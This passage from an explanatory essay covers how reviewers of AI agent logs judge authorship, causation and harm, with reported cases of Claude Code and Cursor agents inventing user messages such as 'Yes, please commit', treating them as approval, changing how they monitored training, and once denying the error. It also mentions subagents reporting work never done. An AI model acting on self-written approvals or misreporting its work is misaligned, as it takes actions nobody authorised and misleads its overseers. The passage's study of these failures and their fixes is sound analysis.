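In April, Dwyer added two cases from other people. A Reddit user's Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an instruction to shut down an expensive AI chip, and then said the user had given the instruction. Another user, nathell, reported that Claude Code asked whether to commit some work (save it to the project's history), answered its own question and treated the answer as approval. Nathell said the software had given the model a new turn because several background commands had just finished, although nobody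 had typed anything.

Also in April, Edward James Young reported in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* that the same thing happened when nobody was at the keyboard. Young and a colleague had left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message that began with "Human:" and then obeyed it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the training, which it followed. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

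A reader who replied to Young had a similar experience in March. Claude Code asked whether to commit some work, a subagent finished, and a message appeared that began "Yes, please commit". The reader interrupted and objected. Claude Code replied that the message had only appeared to come from the user, and that it would disregard it. A model can sometimes correct the error when questioned, although Dwyer got a denial when asking about the unwanted publication.

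These reports are anecdotes, so they don't show how often the error happens, and nobody has published a count of sessions without it. Dwyer suspects that people notice the error only when the AI agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If so, the reports miss many harmless instances.

### Software or model

Dwyer suspected that Claude Code stores some of the model's internal reasoning as user messages. That would explain why the model so confidently attributes this reasoning to the user. But a model that misread a correct label could be just as confident, so its confidence is weak evidence for Dwyer's explanation.

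The wording of the messages counts against this explanation. Internal reasoning doesn't normally include thanks for the model's work or a promise to check a website by hand. Even if software put the text under the wrong label, some model still had to write "That's enough, thanks!", and it might have been a different instance. Dwyer thought that Claude Code was using more subagents at the time, and a parent agent's instruction to a subagent can read much like a user's. This would explain "Please deploy" better than the detailed reply about flights.

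Reports from users of Cursor, another company's coding tool, help to separate the two explanations. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a user running Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor reported that the AI agent offered options A, B and C. A message the user had not sent then appeared, which began with "Human:", gave the date and chose B, and the agent acted on it.

Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. In the first, the software sometimes told the model that a complete reply had been interrupted and that it should continue. In *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation*, another user explained how to reproduce this. If the user does nothing after a reply finishes, the model starts again about five seconds later. In the second fault, the model repeated the tags that Cursor wraps around users' messages, and the software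 did not neutralise them, so the model's text could pass for a real message. Staff later reported that the false interruptions had become much rarer, but they were still working on the invented messages.

The Cursor case makes a fault in the model more likely, because Claude Code and Cursor are different programs and Opus 4.7 invented user messages in both. Readers also told Dwyer about similar errors on ChatGPT's website, which uses neither Anthropic's software nor its models. But the software in the Cursor case may also be partly at fault, since better software would have caught the tags.

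Some readers noticed that the error tends to occur when a conversation nears the limit of the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. That would make sense if models lose track of labels as a conversation grows, but it doesn't rule out a software fault, because long sessions also contain more notices, interruptions and subagents. Another possible trigger is a missing tool result. An independent tracker of Claude Code faults, yurukusa (2026), gives a second-hand account of one bug report in which Opus 4.8 invented both a tool's output and a user's instruction, and links such inventions to cancelled tool calls.

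Anthropic appears to have published no explanation of Dwyer's or Young's cases. In April 2026, it did publish an account of other faults in Claude Code, including one that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. In an independent check, arknill dated the earliest of these faults to 4 March, too late for any of them to explain what Dwyer saw in January. In the same check, arknill found a bug report in which Claude had invented "Human:" messages out of archived documents and acted on them. Anthropic had not replied to the report by 27 April.

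Anthropic partly fixed the problem that summer. Notices that a background task has finished now include a statement that no human input has occurred, which Anthropic describes as "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". The wording suggests that Anthropic knew of such approvals, and the fix fits the cases where the model invented an answer just after a task finished. The model can still write a false approval, but the next notice will contradict it.

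### Experiments on authorship

Two studies tested authorship without trying to deceive the model. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same message in an assistant, user or system turn and asked 25 downloadable models who wrote it. The words never changed, so only the label and its accompanying markers could affect the answer. Seven models recognised the messages in their own turns. The best documented of these, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the answer "you" a probability of 77% when the message was in the assistant turn and at most 7% when it was in a user or system turn.

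The researchers also compared the models' internal numbers for the three versions. In 13 models, the numbers for the version in the model's own turn differed clearly from those for the other two. All seven models that recognised their own messages were among these 13. The other 12 lacked this difference and did not recognise their own messages, even when allowed to reason first. Size only partly predicted the difference, since five models with between 27 and 36 billion parameters lacked it. It would not be surprising if models like these ignored a label.

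To test whether models use this difference, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the models. When they changed the internal values of a message in the model's own turn to those of a user message, the model almost stopped answering "you". The opposite edit led models to attribute a user's message to themselves, though the effect was much stronger in some models than in others. Similar edits in random directions had little effect, and the models could still do arithmetic and recall what the message contained.

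The edits also changed behaviour in a guessing game. In one message, the writer said they would choose the secret number, so the model had to choose it if it had written the message and guess if the user had. The model was never asked who had written the message. Several models played well enough to test, and in each, at least one edit pushed the model towards the wrong part. This kind of evidence was missing for agent and patient roles. However, the conversations were short and artificial, and none of the models was Claude.

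*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six older models could tell words they had made up from words the user had supplied. In some word pairs, the user supplied both words and the model copied the second. In others, the model made up the second word. When asked straight after each pair where the second word had come from, the models were right about all of their own words. When asked only after a whole series of pairs, they were right about 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's, where guessing would give 50%.

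Those averages include sessions in which the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was correct. Without that feedback, accuracy was 38% for the models' own words and 76% for the user's. The models therefore attributed most of their own words to the user, an error in the same direction as "that was your message". After the delay, their confidence also did not predict whether an answer was right once the researchers allowed for other factors, which further weakens Dwyer's argument from the model's certainty. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, though, and newer ones may do much better.

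Neither study measured how much the style of a message matters. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking partly by how the text sounds, so a model that writes "Please deploy" in a user's voice may later attribute those words to the user. The label may also affect how leniently a model judges a text, even if the model never considers who wrote it.

### What a record of the actor settles

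An obvious objection is that the model shouldn't have to infer who said or did what, because the software could record which process ran each command and which keyboard each message came from.

Claude Code now lets one session send a message to another, and the receiving model gets the sender's name with the text. Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging* explains that such a message never counts as the user's consent, even if it says "the user approves". If the message asks for something that needs permission, the user still gets the usual prompt.

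A record of who said what is only as reliable as the check on where each message came from. When a program posts a message into a session, Claude Code may need to check whether that session started the program. On Linux it can verify this with information from the operating system, while on Windows it relies on a secret token that the program must present. An AI agent with access to its own log could also rewrite the log, and Anthropic has added a rule to auto mode that blocks this.

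Authorisation is harder to record than action, as two rules for Claude Code's auto mode in Anthropic's June 2026 release illustrate. Claude Code may not amend a commit unless it made that commit in the same session. A list of who made each commit is enough to apply this rule. Claude Code also may not run certain commands that destroy a set of cloud resources unless the user asked to destroy that particular set. To apply this second rule, a person or a model has to read the user's request and decide what it covers.

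The invented database incident raises the same difficulty. Even a perfect record of actors would answer only some of a reviewer's questions:

| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Who ran the delete command? | The actor field, which names the subagent |
| Who told the subagent to delete the records? | The prompt that started it, which came from the AI agent |
| Did the user authorise the deletion of production data? | The wording of the user's request, which covered only test data |
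| Who said that the address was for testing? | The configuration file, which an engineer had mislabelled weeks earlier |

*What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), an independent analysis of 58 releases, argues that storing only a role and some text with each message isn't enough. It recommends also storing where the message originated, whether a human was involved, which AI agent forwarded it and which commands followed. With these links, a reviewer could trace the delete command back to the user's request in seconds, but would still have to notice that the word "test" in the request didn't match what the command deleted.

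The sender of a message may also differ from the source of its content. On most Claude models, Anthropic lets developers pass on what a user types during a task in a system message. The label then belongs to the developer and the request to the user. The same gap opens up in a subagent's summary. If the subagent reports that "the test database is clean", the actor field correctly names the subagent as the author of the sentence. But the subagent knew the database as the test database only because the file described it that way. An AI agent that repeats the sentence to the user becomes the recorded author of a third version of the engineer's mistake. (Subagents can also report work they never did, which is a separate problem.)

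To trace the claim back, the reviewer has to compare the content of the summary with the subagent's tool results, and those results with the file. The reviewer can use the log to trace the claim as far as the file, which arrived as a tool result. The engineer's name, if anyone recorded it, is in the file's edit history.

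## Causation: which action brought about the outcome

A reviewer who gets every role and author right in the invented database incident still has to decide what caused the loss. "The subagent deleted the data" names the doer but leaves open whether the cause was the deletion, the AI agent's instruction or the engineer's wrong label.

The reviewer is looking for an actual cause, an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts actual causes with general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Models have trouble with general claims too. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes a test with 1,000 medical scenarios in which the evidence was too weak to link a possible cause to an effect. Every model tested systematically inferred a link anyway.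 But a model could avoid that mistake and still fail to work out which of two known dangers led to a particular accident.

### The but-for test

Lawyers use the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the database incident, removing any one of the delete command, the AI agent's instruction, the user's request or the wrong label would have saved the bookings, so at least four events pass the test. That result is correct, because an outcome can have many causes, but it doesn't help the reviewer choose between them.

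In other cases the test gives the wrong answer. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption. The same could happen if the AI agent had started two subagents with the same instruction, and the first had emptied the production database just before the second got there. Neither delete command would pass the test.

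The test also fails in cases philosophers call overdetermination, where two causes take effect together and either would have been enough. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either fire alone would have burned the forest down. Neither the lightning nor the match passes the test, though nothing else started the fire.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give the more practical example of a bank that rejects every woman who applies for a loan and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her. If her score had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, yet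 the bank plainly rejected her because of her gender.

Omissions cause the opposite problem, because too many of them pass the but-for test. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, use a story about Janet, whose job is to oil a factory's machines, and Kate, who works in human resources but also knows how to oil them. Janet forgets to oil a machine, Kate notices and doesn't oil it either, and it breaks down. Kate's omission passes the test, as does that of anyone else who could have oiled the machine. Janet differs from the others because oiling the machine was her job, but job duties aren't part of the test.

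### The Halpern–Pearl definition

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that handles preemption. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. As *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) summarizes the idea, A is a cause of B if, given some suitable condition, B would not have happened without A. In the 2015 version, the condition can only hold other facts fixed as they actually were.

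To apply the definition, a reviewer first needs a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that show how they depend on each other. The rock example needs five variables, each with the value 1 for yes or 0 for no:

- *ST* and *BT*: Suzy throws, Billy throws
- *SH* and *BH*: Suzy's rock hits the bottle, Billy's rock hits the bottle
- *BS*: the bottle shatters

The equations are:

- *SH* = *ST* (Suzy's rock hits if she throws it)
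- *BH* = *BT* and not *SH* (Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit)
- *BS* = *SH* or *BH* (the bottle shatters if either rock hits)

In the story both children throw, so *ST* = 1, *BT* = 1, *SH* = 1, *BH* = 0 and *BS* = 1. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if they keep their actual values and the event changes, the outcome does not happen.
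3. The event has no superfluous parts. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause of it.

Halpern writes the second condition as [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*, where *X* is the event, *x*′ is what it changes to, *W* is the set of other variables, *w* is their actual values and ¬*φ* means the outcome does not happen.

To test Suzy's throw, we keep *BH* at its actual value of 0 and change *ST* to 0. *SH* is then 0, neither rock hits, and the bottle survives. Her throw meets all three conditions, so it is an actual cause. To test Billy's throw, we change *BT* to 0. Suzy still throws, so *SH* and *BS* are still 1. Keeping other variables at their actual values doesn't change this result, because Suzy's rock actually hit the bottle. Billy's throw is therefore not a cause.

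The same method works for the two subagents. If we hold fixed the fact that the second one deleted nothing and remove the first one's command, the bookings survive, so the first command is an actual cause. In Alice's case, we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check. A man who had not failed one would have got the loan, so her gender was a cause of the rejection.

The test of whether Suzy's throw broke the bottle uses a scenario in which Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and Billy somehow misses. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge in *Responsibility and Blame* that this contradicts the assumption that his aim is perfect. Halpern defends the 2015 version by saying that people argue in much the same way. They say that Suzy broke the bottle because her rock hit it and Billy's didn't.

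The versions differ on overdetermination. In the 2001 and 2005 versions, the lightning and the match are each a cause of the forest fire. In the 2015 version, only the two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause", because both would have to change for the forest to survive. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) still describes each of two arsonists as an actual cause.

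This may sound like a quarrel about words, but it can affect which parties count as causes at all. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river and company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Under the 2015 version, the answer depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill them:

| Amount that kills the fish | Actual cause |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company's dumping |
| 80 kg | Company A's dumping only |
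| 50 kg | The two together, but neither alone |

In the 80-kilogram case, courts would typically want to count company B as contributing too. Halpern admits that the right answer isn't clear.

In a harder case for all three versions, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there. The person drinks the coffee and survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the person dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. That seems wrong, because without the antidote there would have been no poison. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already concluded that equations alone are not enough, and added a theory of what normally happens. A reviewer can then rule out the scenario in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote, because it is less normal than what happened,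 but someone has to decide what is normal.

The definition also leaves the reviewer to build the causal model. If the model of the rocks has only three variables (the two throws and the shattering), Suzy and Billy have identical roles, and the model can't show that her throw mattered more. *From Type to Token* (2026) points out that the definition assumes a complete model of the particular case and doesn't explain how to get one from data. A log of an AI agent's run records events but not the equations that connect them, so a reviewer has to work out what would have happened if an event had been different.

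Large systems also take a lot of computing time, because the number of possible sets of variables to hold fixed doubles with each added variable. Twenty variables already give more than a million sets. Urbaniak and colleagues sample the sets and average the results, which gives a score instead of a yes or no. Their method can miss a cause that shows up only with a rare set.

### Degree of causal responsibility

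Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how decisive each cause was. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a particular act. The act's degree of causal responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), or 0 if it is not a cause.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. If one voter switches, the candidate still wins 10–1. But if five others switch first, the result is 6–5, and this voter's switch would then change the winner. So *k* is 5 and the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the winner's supporters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. Those who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

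| Result | Other changes needed (*k*) | Degree for each of the winner's voters |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

The degrees are not shares of a total. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote. Du and Chen (2026) make the same point in *Audita*, where they apply the measure to commands between AI agents. An insurer could not use these numbers directly to split a bill.

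The measure distinguishes a decisive act from one with backups, but it doesn't rank the causes in a chain. In the database incident, the user's request, the AI agent's instruction, the wrong label and the delete command all have a degree of 1, because the bookings would have survived if any one of them had been absent. To argue that the label mattered more than the request, a reviewer needs a reason beyond this measure.

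The degree of responsibility can also change with the causal model. Suzy's throw has a degree of 1/2 in the three-variable model, because there it is decisive only if Billy doesn't throw. In the five-variable model its degree is 1, because Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the modeller rules out the scenario in which Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses, the degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern chose to leave out intentions, so an accident and a deliberate act can have the same degree.

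### Which cause people pick

When people explain what happened, they usually pick out one or two causes. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed to get on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. It would not have broken if either child had stayed off, so each has a degree of 1. But people tend to say that Billy caused it to break, because he broke a rule. People are also more likely to pick actions than omissions, which may be why "the subagent deleted the data" sounds like a fuller explanation than "nobody checked the file".

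Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people choose between a user and an AI system. In their stories, the AI hacked bank accounts after an exchange with a user, and the researchers varied who had decided on this. About 160 people each read one version and rated how far the AI and the user had caused the losses, from 0 to 100:

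| Who decided what | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal (to make money) and the means (hacking) | 62 | 82 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the means | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 |

The AI did the hacking in every version, so participants were not simply picking whoever acted last. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When the user had chosen both the goal and the means, these ratings did not differ clearly between the user and the AI, but the causal ratings for the two still differed by 20 points. This suggests that participants were not simply using the but-for test either.

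Two other results from these experiments are hard to fit with a formal measure. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants rated the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story mentioned the AI's developer, participants rated the developer as a strong cause and the user as less of a cause than when the developer was left out. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, adding another necessary cause to a chain doesn't lower the degree assigned to the others. All the stories were about bank hacking, though, so people might judge differently in a case like the database incident, where nobody meant any harm.

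### How models do on stories and diagrams

The first large comparison between models and people on such stories was MoCa. Nie and colleagues took 144 causal stories from 20 psychology and philosophy papers and asked 25 people about each one, for example whether Billy caused the horse to break. They labelled the stories for six factors:

- whether several events were all necessary or one was enough
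- whether the person knew what they were doing
- whether the relevant norm was a rule or just what usually happens
- whether the event was normal or broke that norm
- whether it was an action or an omission
- when it happened relative to the other events

Nie and colleagues sorted people's answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", with about a third of the stories in each group. GPT-4, the best model, matched people on 43% of the stories, while always giving the same answer would have matched about 35%. The low score is partly due to the "ambiguous" stories, where a model had to recognise that people disagreed. They also compared how much each factor influenced the answers, and found that models weighted the factors quite differently from people. Two models could therefore match people equally often but make different mistakes.

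MoCa tested models that are now several generations old. Zhang, Cong and colleagues used somewhat newer ones and tried to improve their answers with theory. Their benchmark, HCR-Bench, has 1,093 stories, each with a yes-or-no question about a cause. Their method, HCR-Reasoner (earlier called AC-Reason), has three stages:

1. The model lists the events in the story, whether each one happened and in what order.
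2. The model judges whether each possible cause is an actual cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, whether it was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, and whether it broke a norm or was intentional.
3. A fixed set of rules turns these judgments into an answer. For example, if several events were needed together, one that broke a norm or was intentional counts as the cause.

In the factory story, both omissions were necessary for the breakdown, and Kate's was deliberate, so the rules give the answer that Kate's omission caused it. This is also the benchmark's answer. Every model the researchers tested did better with the method:

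| Model | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7% | 64.8% |

Always answering "yes" would score 54%. Telling the models to think step by step did not reliably help. Without the method, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did worse than most of the models that don't reason this way. Most of the improvement came from the rules. When GPT-4 went through the first two stages and then chose an answer itself, it scored only 64.3%.

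These gains probably overstate how much the theory helps. GPT-4o wrote 930 of the stories by reworking 155 others, and the researchers checked the new stories by running their rules on the correct judgments for each. The rules always gave the benchmark's answer, so a model that gets the second stage right on those stories is bound to get the answer right. The benchmark comes from an older set of stories whose answers come from experiments with people. The method also raised GPT-4's score on the causal questions in that set from 62% to 75%, so the improvement isn't only a product of the rewriting.

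Four people who answered 100 of the HCR-Bench questions averaged 66%, which is lower than several models scored with the method. The correct answer to each original story is whatever most people said, even if the vote was 51% to 49%, so someone with reasonable views will often be in the minority and be marked wrong. A model that outscores the four people is good at predicting the majority, but it does not necessarily understand causes better than they do.

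*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) tests models on causal problems that involve no people or norms. It uses neuron diagrams, which philosophers draw to compare theories of causation. Each circle in a diagram either fires or doesn't, and lines show which circles make others fire or stop them from firing. The researchers described 25 diagrams in words and asked whether the last circle fired and what the causes were. In one diagram, C makes D fire, D makes E fire, and C also blocks a backup route from A to E. This has the same structure as a rock-throwing case in which Billy stops as soon as he sees Suzy throw.

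| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

GPT-4 got the backup case right, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 found the correct causes in only one of the 25 diagrams. Some of GPT-4's mistakes had little to do with causation. In one diagram, it correctly found that nothing was blocking the last circle but then concluded that the circle would not fire. Replacing the letters with invented words made no difference in a small test of two newer models, which makes it less likely that the models were repeating memorised answers.

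Vervoort and Nikolaev stress that 25 diagrams are too few to rank models. GPT-4 also had a different task from the other three models, which had to give short answers and name only the earliest causes. Some of the correct answers are based on the researchers' intuitions and on a definition of cause they developed from the same diagrams.

The leading models of 2026 do not seem to have published scores on any of these tests, and they might do much better. Du and Chen's study appeared in August 2026, but its LLM judges ran on older models, mainly Qwen2.5-72B. Du and Chen simulated factory robot accidents with the same structures as real ones and asked the judges who was responsible. The judges did almost perfectly on preemption, where one command never had any effect. They did badly when two commands were each enough to cause the accident, or when the cause was a safety command that nobody sent.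 When nobody had done anything wrong, the judges still named a culprit in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

This is partly because the answer format made the judges name one culprit, so they could not divide responsibility between two commands. The format doesn't explain why they never chose "NONE". Du and Chen's own system made no errors on these accidents, but it uses the same definition of cause as the answer key, so its perfect score doesn't show that the definition is right.

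Two of the accidents had identical transcripts. In one, both commands reached the machines, and either alone would have caused the accident. In the other, a safety lock stopped the second command from having any effect. The judges gave the right answer only for the accident with the safety lock. They could not have told the two accidents apart by reasoning about the transcripts, because the accidents differed in what happened to the machines. Similarly, a log may show that two subagents sent a delete command without showing which one emptied the database.

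### People or a definition as the standard

A model's score on causal questions depends on what counts as the right answer. MoCa and HCR-Bench mainly measure agreement with people, while Du and Chen use a formal definition. The choice matters because these standards can give different answers. They agree on simple cases such as Suzy and Billy, partly because philosophers reject definitions that conflict with strong intuitions. Halpern sees "no way to argue convincingly" that any definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful.

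Agreement with people is sometimes a poor standard for judging a model's causal reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared people and models on general causal reasoning. People treated causes as connected even when the problem defined them as independent, and most models did not. When one cause explained an effect, people also lowered their estimate of another cause less than most models did. A model that matched people more closely on these questions would reason worse. It's also hard to see why a log reviewer should copy people's tendency to see a human as more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing.

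But a formal definition can give answers that nobody should accept, such as that the bodyguard's antidote saved the coffee drinker. Its answers also depend on which variables someone chooses. And in court, agreement with people's judgments has some value of its own, because decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, as Carro and Lagnado point out.

The best standard therefore depends on what the answer is for. A company that wants to prevent another loss needs to know which changes would have saved the bookings. Correcting the label or checking before the deletion would have saved them, whether or not people would call the wrong label or the missing check "the cause". A lawyer who wants to predict what a jury will say needs to know which cause people would pick.

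*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that causing an outcome does not by itself make someone responsible for it. Judgments of responsibility or blame also depend on rules, knowledge and intentions, so a reviewer who goes on to assign blame may count the same fact twice. For example, a model might pick Billy as the cause because he broke a rule, and the reviewer might then blame him more for breaking it. It is safer to ask an LLM judge a narrower question, such as whether the bookings would have survived if the label had been correct. The company can check that answer by running the same task on copies of the databases, which it can't do for a judgment about what "the" cause was.

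## Harm: who was made worse off, and by whom

A reviewer who knows what caused a loss still has to work out who suffered from it, and the roles in a sentence aren't enough to determine that. In the invented database incident, for example, the victims did not fill the patient role.

### Patients and victims

A victim is someone whom an action leaves worse off. Victim and patient coincide in "Ann punched Ben", but they often come apart:

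| Sentence | Patient role | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stole Ben's laptop. | the laptop | Ben |
| Ann forged the will. | the will | the rightful heirs, who aren't in the sentence |
| Ben drank the poisoned coffee. | the coffee | Ben, who fills the agent role |
| The surgeon cut the patient. | the patient | probably nobody |

In the first sentence, Ben appears only as the laptop's owner. Swapping the two names makes Ann the victim, but the laptop is still the patient. A model that mixes up the two people will name the wrong victim, even though neither of them is the patient.

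To judge harm, a model has to know who did what and also how each person fared compared with some alternative. "The surgeon cut the patient" and "the mugger cut the tourist" have the same grammar and the same roles, but the patient probably gains from the operation.

### Worse off than otherwise

On the most widely accepted account of harm, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula. Leaving out background facts about the situation, the harm of an action *a* that led to outcome *y* is:

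*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*y*′ | *a*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y*′) − *U*(*y*))

Here *y*′ is an outcome that might have followed from a default action, such as doing nothing, and *U* measures how well off the person is. *P* is the probability that *y*′ would have followed, given what actually happened. The sum runs over all possible *y*′, and the "max" means only outcomes better than the real one count.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but half of those whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1.

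| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

A decision-maker who looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer either treatment. One who wants to avoid causing harm can multiply the expected harm by a chosen weight and subtract the result from the expected utility. With a weight of 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

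The last two rows of the table depend on a causal model of how the treatments work. A trial cannot measure those rows directly, because no patient both takes and skips the treatment.

### Preemption and failing to benefit

The simple account gives the wrong answer in cases of preemption, which are also a problem for the but-for test of causation. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the simple account implies that Alice did not harm him.

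Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this by using Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause. They also compare the outcome with a default level of well-being. On their definition, an act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

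Bob's default is presumably to keep his own clubs, so the theft meets the first condition. To test the second, we suppose that Alice didn't steal the clubs and that Eve still took nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion by measuring only the direct effect of Alice's theft on Bob and ignoring its effect on Eve.

The simple account also implies harm where there doesn't seem to be any. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) calls such cases one of the account's most serious problems.

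Beckers and colleagues answer that Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so he isn't below his default level. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season, the default would be different and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, they say a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip, even though the causes and the money are the same.

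The difference between harming someone and failing to benefit them matters for AI agents too. Suppose an AI agent notices that a database has no backup and doesn't make one, and the disk fails a week later. The agent harmed the company if the company was relying on it for backups, but only failed to benefit the company if its job was just to write a report. The agent's behavior and the damage are the same in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell them apart without knowing what the agent was supposed to do.

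### The choice of baseline

Both formal accounts need someone to choose a baseline. Richens and colleagues use a default action, while Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being. Each group has found cases where the other's baseline seems to give the wrong result.

Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction in the patient. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did not depart from it, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is whether the drug harmed the patient, so the right default is no treatment. That gives the right answer, but it means someone has to interpret the question before using the formula.

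In the other direction, Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. If the amount Bob started with is his default level, the first condition fails and the theft does not count as harming him. They also argue that holding facts fixed can make an action count as harmful when it isn't. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to rescue him. One enemy sniper shoots the soldier because there is no rescue, and a second would have shot him if there had been one. The officer could not have saved him, but if we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

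This objection is strong because the same move produces both the wrong verdict about the officer and the right verdict about Alice and Eve. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by letting users choose which causal paths count, but they have no general rule for choosing. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives users too much freedom to get whatever answer they want.

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the user includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that can't stop before it reaches a stationary car, so it steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob. If its only other option was to hit the stationary car and injure Bob more seriously, the self-driving car harmed him but did not "strictly" harm him. Bob says he could have steered around the stationary car if he had been warned. If a warning was a real option and Bob is right, the self-driving car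 strictly harmed him.

Rabenberg's *Harm* distinguishes the counterfactual view from a historical view, which compares how someone is doing now with how they were doing before. A log makes the historical comparison easy, because it records the state of the database before and after the deletion. But the comparison can make a drug that slows a patient's illness look harmful, because the patient is still worse off than before. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defends a third view, that harm requires no comparison and is a state that clashes severely with the person's will.

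Alastair Norcross concludes that there are no basic facts about whether an act harms someone, because the answer depends on a baseline set by context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against this view. Someone writing a prompt for an LLM judge can often avoid the dispute by stating the baseline, for example by asking whether the customers are worse off than they would have been if the AI agent had deleted only the test records.

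*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares the predictions an expert makes with a system's help to those the expert would have made alone. Under this baseline, the system can cause harm only in cases that the expert would have got right without it.

### Classifiers that react to words

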